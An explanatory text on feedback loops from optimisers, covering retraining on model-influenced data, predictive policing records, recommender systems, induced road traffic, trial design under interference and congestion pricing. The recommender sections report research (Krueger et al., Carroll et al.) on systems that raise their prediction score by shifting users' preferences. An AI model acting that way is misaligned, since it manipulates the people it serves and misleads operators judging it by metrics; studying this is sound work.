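*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) examines what a model converges to when its own influence on the data is strong. Suppose a platform predicts how long people will watch each video and displays the videos with the highest predictions more prominently. Watch time then has two parts. One is the *stable signal*, which doesn't depend on the model and might reflect the video's quality. The other is the extra time that comes from prominence, which equals some multiple b of the prediction.

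If the stable signal for a video is s minutes, each retraining replaces the old prediction f with s + bf. When b is below 1, the prediction settles at s/(1 − b). If b is 0.5 for two videos with signals of 4 and 2 minutes, their predictions settle at 8 and 4 minutes. The platform's initial predictions no longer matter, and the better video still has twice the watch time of the other.

If b is above 1, the predictions grow without limit. Hardt shows that a penalty on large predictions can prevent this by dividing each new prediction by 1 + δ, where the platform chooses δ. With b at 1.2 and δ at 0.5, the predictions for the two videos settle at 13.3 and 6.7 minutes, so their ratio is unchanged even though the model's influence is stronger than the signal.

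The ratio may change when prominence helps some videos more than others. For example, b might stay at 0.5 for the first video but be 0.8 for the second, perhaps because its thumbnail attracts people once they see it.

| | Stable signal | b | After 2 retrainings | After 7 | Final prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First video | 4 minutes | 0.5 | 6.0 | 7.94 | 8 |
| Second video | 2 minutes | 0.8 | 3.6 | 7.90 | 10 |

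Both predictions start at zero. The second video overtakes the first only at the eighth retraining, so an engineer who checked the ranking after a few rounds would see nothing wrong. Hardt's mathematics allows for such uneven effects and for a stable point that no longer matches the stable signal. In practice, retraining favours whatever has some appeal of its own and responds strongly to being promoted.

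The engineer could spot this early by looking at how fast the predictions change. The second video's prediction rises by 2 minutes and then by 1.6, so b = 1.6/2 = 0.8, and she can calculate that the prediction will settle at 10 minutes. Hardt proves that three consecutive models are enough for this calculation, as long as nothing else about the audience changes.

A signal can be stable without indicating quality. If people reliably click on misleading headlines whatever the model predicts, those clicks are part of the stable signal.

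Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models trained partly on text that earlier models wrote. If each new model reproduces its training text perfectly, and people always write a fifth of that text, the share of the output that reflects the first model's quirks shrinks by a fifth each round. Real models learn from finite samples, so a rare expression can drop out by chance. A steady supply of human writing can bring the expression back, but it could not return if all the training text came from models.

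### Applicants who adapt to the model

Loan applicants can also change the data the bank sees. *Strategic classification* studies people who alter their own data to get a better decision, and Perdomo and colleagues treat it as a special case of performative prediction. The institution first deploys a model, and each person then decides whether a better score is worth the effort or expense of changing their data.

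The simulation by Perdomo and colleagues starts with real credit records and assumes that applicants can change some features, such as their number of open credit lines, but not others, such as their age. Suppose each open credit line adds 2 points to an applicant's risk score, and closing c lines is a burden to her equivalent to c² points. Her net gain is 2c − c², which is highest when she closes one line. Perdomo and colleagues follow the usual assumption that closing the line doesn't affect whether she repays.

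If closing a credit line is equally hard for every applicant, they all close one and their scores all fall by 2 points. The bank can restore its old decisions by lowering the cutoff by 2 points. No applicant has gained an advantage, but anyone who kept the extra line would now be at a disadvantage, so they all continue to give it up. Real applicants differ in how easily they can close an account, so the score partly measures that ability instead of the risk of default.

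Some adaptation is useful. Someone who starts paying her bills on time to improve her credit score may also become less likely to default. The simulation omits this effect by design, so it represents manipulation better than it represents real improvements in creditworthiness.

### Patrols and crime records

Police records depend on where officers go. Predictive policing software uses past records to forecast where crime will occur, and the police send patrols there. Those patrols then record crimes that officers would have missed elsewhere.

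In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) tested predictive policing using drug crime in Oakland, California. They ran police records through the published algorithm of PredPol, a company that sold crime-prediction software to police departments, and compared the forecasts with an estimate of drug use based on public health surveys. According to an American Mathematical Society article summarising the data, people across the city used illegal drugs at about the same rate, but some neighbourhoods had around 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside them.

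The algorithm would have targeted mainly Black and Latino neighbourhoods. When the simulated police followed its forecasts and added what they found to the records, the forecasts matched actual drug use even less, and patrols kept returning to the same places.

PredPol objected that its product did not predict drug crimes, because officers can enforce drug laws selectively, according to Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. The objection fairly limits the result, since burglaries usually enter the records through victims' reports, wherever the police are. It also implies that the loop is a danger for crimes that officers mostly find themselves.

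The Markup (2021) notes that Lum and Isaac had no predictions from an actual deployment. It also describes a Los Angeles study in which PredPol's founders found that people of colour made up a similar share of arrests whether the software or human analysts chose the locations. This result does not rule out a feedback loop, because analysts who rely on the same records can produce the same loop.

### Why the records cannot correct themselves

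*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the Oakland result with an urn of red and black balls. Each ball stands for a recorded crime, red for area A and black for area B. Every day somebody draws a ball at random and puts it back, and the only officer goes to the matching area. If she finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

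Suppose the two areas have equal crime, but the records start with 60 crimes in A and 40 in B. A gets 60 per cent of the patrols at first and so produces about 60 per cent of the new records. A's long-run share of patrols is random but usually ends up between 50 and 70 per cent. The officer never collects evidence that the areas have equal crime, because she records more crime where she spends more time.

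If two areas' crime rates differ at all, the one with more crime eventually gets every patrol. Ensign and colleagues use rates of 10 and 11 per cent as an example. When each area gets half the patrols, the area with the higher rate produces 52.4 per cent of new records. Once it gets 52.4 per cent of patrols, it produces a slightly larger share of records, and its share of both keeps rising towards 100 per cent.

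This describes the very long run, and how long it takes depends heavily on how much the areas' crime rates differ. If each area starts with one record and the rates are 10 and 11 per cent, it would typically take about 35 billion recorded crimes for the second area to get 90 per cent of the patrols. With rates of 10 and 20 per cent, it would take about 90. For areas with similar crime rates, the more immediate danger is that an uneven starting record persists. Discarding old records speeds up the runaway because new ones then make up more of the total.

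Crimes reported by residents weaken the loop because they enter the records regardless of where police patrol. Estimates of drug use in two Oakland areas implied that one should get 56.7 per cent of patrols. If the model learns only from crimes that police discover, that area gets all the patrols in the long run. If reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives it about 60 per cent. The remaining error is fairly small, but the calculation assumes that residents report crime at its true rate in both areas. If people in a heavily policed area start calling the police less, or more, the reports will also be inaccurate.

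Ensign and colleagues propose discarding discovered crimes in proportion to how often the police visit an area. Suppose area A gets 90 per cent of patrols and area B gets 10. The police then keep 10 per cent of the records from A and 90 per cent of those from B. In both areas, the number of records kept is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 times the crime rate, so the remaining records reflect the difference in crime but not the difference in patrols.

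They tested the correction on simulated patrols in Oakland. The busiest area had 609 recorded drug incidents and a randomly chosen area had 7, although survey estimates implied that drug use was only about 1.6 times as high in the busiest area. The urn model sent all patrols to the busiest area without the correction, but with it that area's share of patrols approached 61 per cent, which matched its share of the estimated drug use.

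When PredPol's own algorithm was run for 300 simulated years, the uncorrected forecasts fluctuated wildly from one run to the next. The corrected forecasts varied around the right share but were still noisy, probably partly because discarding records leaves less data to learn from.

The correction also assumes that an officer is equally likely to record a given crime in either area. If officers search people more aggressively in one neighbourhood, each visit there yields more records, and the correction counts the extra records as extra crime. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might not work once crime data stop reflecting true crime rates.

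### Clicks that earlier recommendations shaped

Recommender systems, the software that picks which videos, songs or products to show people, also influence the data they learn from. Suppose two films are equally good and half of the people shown either one click on it. If the system shows the first film to 600 people and the second to 400, it records 300 clicks and 200. A system that only counted clicks would promote the first film more heavily next time.

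Dividing each film's clicks by the number of times it appeared would show that the films are equally popular, much as the correction to the crime records allows for patrols. This correction would not be enough if one film always appeared at the top of the screen, where people are more likely to notice it.

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017), Chaney and colleagues simulated what happens when a recommendation system keeps learning from choices it has influenced. *T-RECS* (2021), a paper on a tool for such simulations, explains the set-up. Each simulated user sees a list that mixes items the system expects her to like with randomly chosen ones. She picks one with only a rough idea of how much she will enjoy it, and an item's position on the list affects whether she notices it. The researchers then compare systems that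 train once with systems that retrain repeatedly on users' choices.

Retraining made simulated users' behaviour more alike without a matching increase in how much they enjoyed what they chose. People with the same tastes should see many of the same things, but these users became more alike than they would have if everyone had received the recommendations that best suited their actual preferences. Retraining also changed which items users consumed and increased the recommender system's influence over what became popular.

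Recommendations could narrow what each user sees and drive users apart into private bubbles, which is the common worry, or they could bring all users towards the same few items. The simulation supports the second possibility, but its users have fixed tastes, so it cannot show what happens when recommendations change what people like.

### Raising the score by changing the users

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger et al., 2020) considers a recommender judged on how accurately it predicts clicks. Suppose a user clicks on politics 60 per cent of the time and on sport the rest of the time. The best constant guess is politics, which is right 60 per cent of the time. If a month of provocative political stories raises her share of political clicks to 90 per cent, the same guess is right 90 per cent of the time because she has become more predictable.

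The designers intended the system to raise its score by learning about its users, but it can also do so by changing them. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive to change users "hidden" if the system does not act on it. A change in training can make the system start acting on it. For example, a system that learns only from the next click gets no credit for changing what a user will click on next month. If engineers start training it on a whole month of clicks, it can score higher by showing the user a story that makes their later choices easier to predict, even if the metric on the company's dashboard stays the same.

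In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll and colleagues (2022) measured how recommender systems affected simulated users whose preferences could change. They trained one system only to satisfy users and another with a penalty for shifting users' preferences, then scored the same recommendations against three sets of preferences.

| Preferences used for scoring | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
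|---|---|---|
| Those users ended up with | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those users started with | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those users would have developed under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The system without the penalty scored 2.21 higher than the one with it when judged by the preferences it had created, but 6.29 lower when judged by the preferences users had at the start. A company that measured satisfaction only after the recommendations had taken effect would choose the wrong system and would have no complaints from users to warn it. The pattern was similar when the systems trained on an estimated model of the users instead of their true behaviour. The system without the penalty then scored 6.40 by final preferences and −1.24 by initial ones.

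The simulation shows that this can happen, but how much it happens on a real platform depends on how easily recommendations change people's tastes. Users' initial preferences are also not always the right standard. If someone was bored by opera at first but came to love it, judging her current recommendations by her old tastes would make them look bad. The third row of the table partly deals with this by letting tastes develop under random recommendations, but she might never have heard enough opera that way to like it.

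## Forecasting and testing the response before deployment

Many of the responses described so far were broadly predictable. People drive more on faster roads, and managers pay attention to figures that could get them fired. Before deploying an optimiser, a designer can estimate how large the response will be and test part of it on real users. Both the estimate and the test are easy to get wrong, and an ordinary randomised trial can make a benefit look several times larger than it is.

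### A forecast in five steps

Suppose a city is considering software that retimes the traffic lights along a main road. If traffic stayed the same, the software would cut a 30-minute trip by 10 per cent, or three minutes.

The designer starts by listing everyone the change would affect and how each could respond. Drivers on the main road could travel more often. Bus passengers could start driving, and people who use the back streets could switch to the main road. Drivers on the cross streets may wait longer at red lights and look for another route.

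Goodwin's list of possible responses to transport schemes includes several that are easy to forget. Colleagues who shared a car may drive separately. A family may stop combining the school run with the shopping. Someone may drive to a meeting they would otherwise have joined by video, and a retailer may change the size or location of its warehouses. The more of these responses a model leaves out, the more likely it is to underestimate induced traffic.

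Next, the designer draws the loops, with an arrow from each quantity to whatever it affects. An arrow gets a plus sign if the two quantities move in the same direction and a minus sign if they move in opposite directions. A loop with an odd number of minus signs is balancing, and a loop with an even number is reinforcing. In this city, more traffic makes the trip longer (plus), and a longer trip discourages driving (minus), so that loop is balancing. More traffic also means fewer bus passengers (minus). With fewer passengers, the company runs fewer buses (plus), and with fewer buses, more people drive (minus). That loop has two minus signs, so it is reinforcing.

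The city then has to put a number on each arrow. It can use its own records to work out how traffic affects the length of the trip, but it will probably have to take the drivers' elasticity from studies of other places. Suppose one per cent more traffic makes the trip one per cent longer, and the elasticity rises from 0.2 after a month to 1 after five years. The small-change formula for the offset share gives these results.

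| Time after launch | Drivers' elasticity | Offset share | Minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| One month | 0.2 | 0.17 | 2.5 |
| One year | 0.5 | 0.33 | 2.0 |
| Five years | 1 | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| Five years, with cuts to the buses | 1 | 0.63 | 1.1 |

The last row assumes that for every 1 per cent car traffic has already grown, bus cuts add another 0.4 per cent. The designer can also use the table to decide what to study further. If the five-year elasticity could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5, the saving without bus cuts could be anywhere from 2.0 minutes down to 1.2, a range of 0.8 minutes. Bus cuts would reduce the saving by about 0.4 minutes, half that range, and the designer might be able to find out whether to expect them by phoning the bus company.

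The forecast of what would happen without the software also needs to account for feedback. Suppose traffic would grow by 6 per cent over five years if the trip still took 30 minutes. Without the software, the trip would get slower and deter some of those new drivers, so traffic would grow by less than 6 per cent.

| How the planner treats drivers' responses | Trip without the software | Trip with it | Forecast saving |
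|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 31.8 | 28.8 | 3.0 |
| Includes them only in the forecast with the software | 31.8 | 29.4 | 2.4 |
| Includes them in both forecasts | 30.9 | 29.4 | 1.5 |

Correcting only one of the forecasts removes less than half of the error here, and in other cases it can increase the error. If traffic would otherwise grow by 20 per cent, the correct saving is still 1.5 minutes. Ignoring the response gives a saving of 3 minutes, and correcting only one forecast gives 4.5. National Highways told Goodwin that it now always allows for the response in the baseline, but he is less sure about some local authority schemes.

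### California's calculator

ITS-Davis' *Let's be Honest About Highway Expansions* explains that Caltrans, California's transport department, must estimate how much extra driving a highway expansion will cause and commit to offsetting at least part of it. The quickest way to make the estimate is with an online calculator developed by the National Center for Sustainable Transportation. A planner enters the region, the type of road and the length of new lane. The calculator then multiplies the percentage increase in lanes by the region's existing traffic and an elasticity, which is the percentage increase in driving for each 1% increase in lanes.

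According to Caltrans' *NCST Calculator Truck Adjustment*, the elasticity is 1 for interstates and 0.75 for other large highways. An elasticity of 1 means assuming that each new lane mile will carry as much traffic as the average existing one. For 6.41 new lane miles of interstate around San Francisco, the calculator gives 135,890 extra miles of driving a day, or about 21,200 per lane mile.

The calculator takes a few minutes to use and draws on evidence from many cities. But if lane length is a fair measure of capacity, an elasticity of 1 is also an offset share of 1, so its results rest on the assumption that widening an interstate will save nobody any time. A planner cannot use it to find out which of two widenings would relieve more congestion.

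The calculator gives its estimates a margin of plus or minus 20 per cent. NCST's *Updating the Induced Travel Calculator* says there is too little evidence to use different elasticities for congested and uncongested roads, urban and rural areas, or different types of lane. This is a reason to expect the average elasticity to be wrong for many roads. Caltrans' *Updated Estimates of Induced Travel Demand from Roadway Expansions* (2025) describes a project, due to finish in November 2026, to work out local adjustments.

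Caltrans also lets planners leave out heavy lorries, which lowers the interstate elasticity from 1 to 0.71. This changes the answer by more than the calculator's margin of error. Leaving them out may suit the state's rules on driving, but congestion forecasts still have to include lorries because they take up road space.

### The four-stage model

Planners of most large road schemes use a far more detailed model, which works out traffic in four stages. *Trip generation* estimates how many trips people make from each district, using factors such as income and car ownership. *Distribution* matches starting points with destinations, with fewer trips between places that are further apart. *Mode split* divides the trips between cars and public transport. *Assignment* puts the cars on particular roads.

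Suppose a traffic model starts with 1,000 people who leave a suburb for work each morning. Its distribution step sends 400 of them to the city centre, its mode split step puts 250 of those in cars, and its assignment step routes 200 of the cars along the motorway. If an engineer adds a lane and reruns only the assignment step, at most 50 more of these cars can use the motorway, because the model assumes that nobody changes destination or switches from train to car. If she also feeds the shorter travel time back into the mode split, some of the 150 train passengers can switch to driving. If she feeds it back into distribution, some of the other 600 people can take jobs in the centre.

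Travel forecasts most often leave out the effect of transport projects on land use. *Assessment of California MPO Travel Demand Forecasting Models* examined the models of California's 18 regional planning agencies and found only one with explicit feedback between transport and land use. SSTI's *Caltrans review finds outdated and misunderstood models hinder project analysis* (2025) describes a later review for Caltrans, which found that most of the models rely on a single forecast of where people will live and work. These models therefore assume the same pattern of housing whether or not the state builds a highway.

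Volker and Handy (2025), in *Review of the Travel Demand Model Benchmarking Method*, cite a test of three regional models in which leaving out land use exaggerated the time savings by up to 236 per cent. They also point out that most models set maximum speeds too low, which makes long trips look less attractive than they are.

Newer *activity-based* models simulate people's daily plans and generally capture more of the response. But they use random draws, so two runs of the same forecast give slightly different traffic. Planners of new toll lanes on I-680, a freeway east of San Francisco, expected them to add about 100,000 miles of driving a day to a network that would carry 115 million. A random difference of 0.1 per cent between two runs would exceed the effect of the lanes.

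These equilibrium models do not show how long the response takes or how accurate they are. Goodwin notes that their traffic forecasts never come with statistical margins of error. Forecasters instead vary inputs such as income and fuel prices, which shows how sensitive the result is to those inputs but not how much the model itself might be wrong by.

### When the tools disagree

Caltrans tells planners to use the calculator, or a model that passes a checklist and comes within 20 per cent of the calculator's answer. If the model fails the checklist, they can adjust it to match the calculator. The I-680 planners adjusted their four-stage model until it gave almost the same result as the calculator for 6.41 miles of ordinary lane, then used the adjusted model to forecast the effect of the toll lanes.

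For the option with the most extra traffic, which had about 7.5 miles of toll lane, the model gave 102,985 extra miles of driving a day. The calculator's method would give about 159,000, so the model's answer was 35 per cent lower. (Volker and Handy's summary puts the gap at up to 54 per cent, but that is how far the calculator's figure exceeds the model's.)

The planners said the toll would limit the new lane to about 1,650 vehicles an hour, compared with more than 2,000 in an ordinary lane. Volker and Handy reply that toll and carpool lanes seem to attract as much traffic as ordinary ones. They cite four Californian projects. The three with toll or carpool lanes had short-run elasticities between 0.33 and 0.84, while the one with only ordinary lanes had an elasticity of 0.15. But that project doubled the number of lanes, while the others added 14 to 67 per cent, and across all four, larger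 expansions had lower elasticities. The low figure may therefore reflect the project's size more than the type of lane.

Volker and Handy work at the institute that maintains the calculator, and much of the case against the models comes from comparing their estimates with the calculator's. In one comparison, model estimates were as low as a tenth of the calculator's. This shows how much the tools can differ, but not which is right. Volker and Handy also cite better evidence, from a study of hundreds of finished road projects in the United States and Europe. Where the projects added capacity, traffic soon after opening was higher on average than forecast. Induced traffic or faster general growth could explain the difference.

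Tuning a model to the calculator makes their results agree more closely but does not make either more accurate. It is still useful because the calculator gives only a total, while the model shows which roads the traffic would use and how fast it would move. Planners need those details to estimate pollution.

Anyone who doubts an official forecast can use the *Minnesota Induced Travel Calculator* to work backwards to the elasticity the forecast implies, then compare that with published estimates. The forecast for I-680 implies an elasticity of about 0.65. That would be unremarkable for the first few years but low for the long run, if the calculator's elasticity of 1 is right.

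The best way to estimate induced travel remains in dispute. Volker reports in *Assessing Induced Travel Methodology Trends and Value of Further State Technical Guidance* that the Los Angeles transport authority and a group acting for 26 rural counties have both criticised California's approach and proposed their own. ITS-Davis concedes that the profession may never agree on the best method.

### Forrester's city

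A *system simulation* calculates how a whole system changes from one period to the next, so it can include delays and reinforcing loops that a calculator leaves out and an equilibrium model does not show. Goodwin reports some interest in using such methods for British transport forecasts.

A famous example is the simulated city in Forrester's *Urban Dynamics* (1969). It occupies a fixed area of land, where homes and businesses age and decay. People move in when the city is more attractive than elsewhere and leave when it is less so. When the government in the simulation built low-cost housing, the city got poorer, because the housing took up land that firms could have used and attracted more people than there were jobs for.

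Critics objected that this conclusion followed from the assumptions. To illustrate, suppose a much simpler city has 50,000 jobs and 55,000 workers, so 9.1 per cent of workers are unemployed. The government then builds 2,000 homes, with one worker in each.

| Assumption about the new homes | Jobs | Workers | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| They displace firms with 1,000 jobs, and newcomers fill them all | 50,000 − 1,000 | 57,000 | 14.0% |
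| They stand on derelict land, and newcomers fill half of them | 50,000 | 56,000 | 10.7% |
| They stand on derelict land, and residents of crowded flats fill them all | 50,000 | 55,000 | 9.1% |

The arithmetic is correct in every row. Whether the housing does harm depends on how much derelict land the city has and who moves into the homes, and rerunning the simulation cannot determine either. Forrester based many of his model's relationships on judgement instead of estimating them from the records of real cities.

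Every forecast depends on its assumptions, even one from a simple calculation. This is a bigger problem for a large simulation because it is harder to see which of its many assumptions produced the result. A modeller can partly address this by changing the assumptions one at a time and reporting which changes reverse the conclusion. She can also check whether the model reproduces events that she did not use to build it. Even a simulation that passes both tests is weak evidence for an exact number, but it can reveal a slow feedback loop that nobody had thought to look for.

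### Why an ordinary trial misleads

An experiment avoids many of these assumptions because real people respond to the change. The usual design gives the change to a randomly chosen group and compares them with everyone else. This works well for a headache pill, since one patient's pill doesn't affect another patient's headache. It works less well on a road, where the two groups share the same space and a change given to one can affect the other.

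Suppose 2,000 people each drive to work on a motorway that takes 20 + 0.01x minutes, where x is the number of cars on the road, so the trip takes 40 minutes. An app company finds an empty side road that takes 15 + 0.03x minutes and sends a random 1 per cent of the drivers along it. Those 20 drivers arrive in 15.6 minutes, while the other 1,980 take 39.8. The company announces that its app saves 24.2 minutes, the difference between the two groups.

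It then gives the app to everybody. Drivers move to the side road until both routes take equally long, which happens when 625 of them are on it. Every trip now takes 33.75 minutes, so the app saves each driver 6.25 minutes, about a quarter of the saving seen in the trial.

A larger trial would give a different wrong answer.

| Share of drivers sent to the side road | Their trip | Everyone else's trip | Saving the trial shows | True average saving |
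|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.6 | 39.8 | 24.2 | 0.4 |
| 10% | 21.0 | 38.0 | 17.0 | 3.7 |
| 31.25% | 33.75 | 33.75 | 0 | 6.25 |
| 50% | 45.0 | 30.0 | −15.0 | 2.5 |

If 31.25 per cent of drivers take the side road, the trial would show no benefit, even though everyone gets to work 6.25 minutes sooner than before. Drivers who stay on the motorway save as much time as those who leave it, so comparing the two groups shows no difference. If half the drivers take the side road, the app appears to do harm, although the average trip is still shorter than it was without the app.

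Statisticians call this problem *interference*, because treating one person changes the outcome for another. Repeating the 1 per cent trial for a year would not help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of what happens when 20 people use a nearly empty road.

The remedy is to compare the whole network with and without the app. A simulation can do this easily. Cornacchia and colleagues, for example, compared each Italian city's total emissions at different levels of app use, instead of comparing vehicles that followed an app with vehicles that did not. On real roads, a company can apply a change to the whole of some cities and not others, or turn it on and off in the same city.

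### Whole cities, on and off

The first of these designs is a *cluster trial*, which assigns whole groups at random. If two cities are far apart, rerouting drivers in one has almost no effect on traffic in the other. But a trial with ten cities has only ten units to compare, however many trips people make in them.

Suppose average speeds are around 40 kilometres an hour but typically differ between cities by about 5. With five cities in each group, chance alone would often produce a gap of 3 kilometres an hour between the groups, which could hide a real improvement of 2 per cent, or 0.8 kilometres an hour. Comparing each city with its own earlier speed would help, unless something else changed in the meantime.

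A *switchback experiment* turns the change on and off for a whole system in alternating periods, so each city is compared with itself. Suppose the average speed in a city varies by about 1 kilometre an hour from day to day. With 90 days on and 90 days off in each of ten cities, chance would typically shift the overall result by only about 0.05 kilometres an hour, so the improvement of 0.8 would be obvious. This calculation assumes that each day's random variation is independent of the previous day's, which is not quite true if, for example, a snowstorm slows traffic for a week.

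Google used this design to test whether its navigation app could relieve congestion. Arora and Kreidieh (2026) describe the experiment in *The power of collaboration*, and the results appeared in *Nature Cities* the same year. In each of ten large American cities, the researchers picked roughly 100 regularly congested stretches of road. For six months, they alternated between treatment days and days when the app gave its usual advice. On treatment days, the app treated those stretches as slower than they were, so it sent drivers another way if an alternative took about as long.

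Fewer than 2 per cent of the observed trips got different advice. Even so, the median increase in speed on the targeted stretches was about 2 per cent, and fuel use per mile there fell by 0.5 to 1 per cent. Across all the affected roads, including those that received diverted traffic, speeds rose by about 0.35 per cent, and by 0.5 per cent in the morning and afternoon peaks.

The smaller figure is the better guide to whether the city gained, because traffic on the targeted stretches would also speed up if the jam had simply moved to another road. A company that measured only those stretches would have reported an improvement nearly six times as large. In Atlanta, the change spread traffic from the central highway across many roads around the edge of the city, each with room for a few more cars.

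This is much stronger evidence than the simulations of navigation apps, because it comes from real drivers on real roads. It also confirms that a central planner can improve, at least slightly, on the routes drivers would otherwise take. But a driver on a longer route can go faster and still arrive later, so higher speeds don't necessarily mean shorter journey times. Arora and Kreidieh are engineers at Google, which has an interest in showing that its app improves traffic, and nobody outside the company could repeat the experiment without its help. Their collaborators included Cabannes, whose earlier research had linked navigation apps to congestion on local streets.

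The experiment does not show what would happen if Google diverted 20 per cent of trips. The first cars to leave a jam fill the emptiest alternative routes, as with the side road beside the motorway. Running the experiment at several levels, such as 2, 5 and 10 per cent of trips, would show where the benefit starts to shrink.

### Responses that take months

Alternating treatment days with ordinary days also cannot detect slow responses. Suppose the new routing makes driving so much easier that someone buys a car. She drives it on both kinds of day, so the extra traffic appears equally in both, and subtracting one from the other removes it. Running the experiment longer would not help, because it would only add more days of each kind.

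On the quieter road in the earlier arithmetic, the long-run response cancelled a third of the gain. If the city's roads behaved the same way, the improvement of 0.35 per cent would eventually shrink to about 0.23 per cent, but the switchback would still measure 0.35 per cent. Arora and Kreidieh estimate that the routing could save thousands of tonnes of carbon dioxide per city each year, which holds only if people do not drive more as traffic improves.

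Habits that form quickly can also distort the result. A driver who discovers a good back route on a Tuesday may use it again on Wednesday, when the app no longer recommends it. The two kinds of day then become more alike, and the experiment underestimates the effect of the change. Longer blocks, such as alternating weeks, reduce this problem but leave fewer blocks to compare.

A *staggered roll-out* is more useful for responses that take years. The company makes the change permanent in some places before others and compares the two groups until the later places get it too. In *Navigating Change*, Jerch, La Nauze and Peng studied a Google Maps feature that shows where buses and trains are in real time. The feature reached 128 public transport systems at different dates. Three years after a system got it, ridership per person was 14 per cent higher, and surveys suggested that some commuters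 had switched from cars.

Passengers who need months to trust a bus would hardly have changed their habits for a feature that disappeared every other day. But Google does not appear to have chosen the dates at random, so the result relies on the assumption that the early systems were not about to gain passengers anyway. A company that plans ahead can randomise the order. It could run a switchback first to measure the immediate effect, then introduce the change city by city to measure the slower effect.

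### Checking afterwards

British road evaluations show that years of monitoring can still produce a poor estimate of the effect it was meant to measure. National Highways has evaluated around 100 schemes finished since 2002. Until 2024, it compared traffic on them with forecasts that were too high instead of with traffic on similar unimproved roads, so it tended to underestimate induced traffic.

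Goodwin's account suggests that officials already knew about the problem. In the early 1990s, traffic on new roads exceeded forecasts, which looked like induced traffic. The government replied that its national forecasts had been too low and that evaluators should adjust for this. When the national forecasts later turned out too high, the same adjustment would have revealed more induced traffic, but nobody applied it. National Highways reported that a large and growing majority of its schemes showed no sign of induced traffic.

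It published these findings without naming the schemes, which made them hard to check. In 2017 Sloman and colleagues, working for the countryside charity CPRE, compared a sample of named schemes with unimproved roads in the same regions. They found about as much induced traffic as the 1994 committee had, or more. National Highways adopted essentially the same method in 2024.

Four traffic counts are enough to estimate induced traffic. Suppose traffic on an improved road rises from 50,000 vehicles a day to 60,000, while traffic on a similar unimproved road rises from 40,000 to 44,000. The improved road would have reached 55,000 if its traffic had grown at the same rate, so the estimated induced traffic is 5,000 vehicles a day, or about 9 per cent of 55,000.

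Suppose 1,000 of the vehicles on the improved road had moved there from the comparison road. Without that shift, the comparison road would have reached 45,000 vehicles, so the improved road's expected traffic is 56,250. After subtracting the 1,000 that changed route, only 2,750 vehicles are new, and the estimate falls from 9 per cent to 5. An evaluator can reduce this interference by choosing a comparison road too far away to serve the same trips.

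One of the first reports to use the new method covers a stretch of the M1 motorway in northern England. It attributes any traffic growth above the national and regional trends to the scheme. The evaluators lowered their rating of the scheme's value for money, from high to low on one section and from high to medium on another, mainly because it had not saved as much time as expected. Goodwin welcomes the method but does not treat the result as a good measure of induced traffic, because the data end in 2022 and the pandemic had disrupted travel.

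Goodwin recommends recalculating induced traffic for every scheme since 2002, with separate figures for cars, vans and lorries. A single scheme rarely provides enough evidence, because evaluators usually accept a forecast within 15 per cent of the actual traffic. Induced traffic of 10 per cent, which Goodwin says is not uncommon, can go undetected within that margin. If the errors in 100 schemes were independent and typically about 15 per cent, the error in their average would be only about 1.5 per cent. Averaging reduces only random errors, though. It would not have removed the bias from comparing every road with a forecast that was too high, however many schemes were included.

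## Designs that keep the gain

When a forecast or trial shows that people's responses will undo much of a gain, the designer can charge for the extra use, choose a different objective, or limit how far the optimiser may change people's behaviour. Each remedy acts on a different part of the loop and has its own drawbacks.

### Charging for the use that would grow

A faster road attracts extra drivers because trips take less time. A toll can offset that saving, so fewer extra drivers come and the road stays faster.

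In the earlier example, 1,000 commuters choose between a ring road that always takes 60 minutes and a direct road that takes 0.06 minutes for every car on it. If they all value their time at $40 an hour, a $10 toll puts them off as much as another 15 minutes of driving.

| Toll on the direct road | Cars on the direct road | Minutes on the direct road | Average trip in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1,000 | 60 | 60 |
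| $10 | 750 | 45 | 48.75 |
| $20 | 500 | 30 | 45 |
| $30 | 250 | 15 | 48.75 |

The best toll is $20, which equals the cost of the delay each driver causes. With 500 cars on the direct road, one more car would add 0.06 minutes to each of the other 500 trips, a total of 30 minutes, worth $20. A $30 toll works no better than a $10 one, because it leaves too much of the direct road empty.

The toll alone makes none of these drivers better off. Those on the direct road save half an hour but pay $20 for it, and the others still take an hour. The entire benefit is the $10,000 the toll raises each morning, so the commuters gain only if the government spends it on something they value.

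A city could instead issue 500 permits a day. Traffic would be the same, but the city would have to decide who got the permits, and it would raise no money if it gave them away. *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2025) notes that driving bans in cities such as Santiago and Mexico City can reduce congestion but target the wrong trips. A ban based on number plates also gives families a reason to buy a second car.

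### New York's congestion charge

On 5 January 2025, New York began charging most passenger vehicles $9 a day to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street. The full charge applies from 5 am to 9 pm on weekdays and from 9 am to 9 pm at weekends, and it falls to $2.25 overnight. Taxi trips cost an extra 75 cents and ride-hailing trips an extra $1.50.

The average weekday speed in the zone rose 18 per cent, from 8.2 miles an hour in the months before the toll to 9.7 in the first two months after it. But traffic in other American cities also got faster that winter. Cook and colleagues therefore used Google Maps data to estimate how New York's speeds had moved with those of other large cities before the toll. They then predicted what New York's speeds would have been without the toll, and took the difference between actual and predicted speeds as the toll's effect. The method allows for shared influences,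 such as winter weather, that affect each city by a different amount. The estimate would be wrong if something else had changed New York's traffic at the same time.

The revised version of *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the toll raised speeds in the zone by 11 per cent. The gain was 15 per cent in the first four months and 10 per cent after that, which is consistent with some drivers coming back once they learned that the roads were faster. If so, their return erased about a third of the early gain. The rest remained because every trip into the zone still carried the toll, however fast the roads became.

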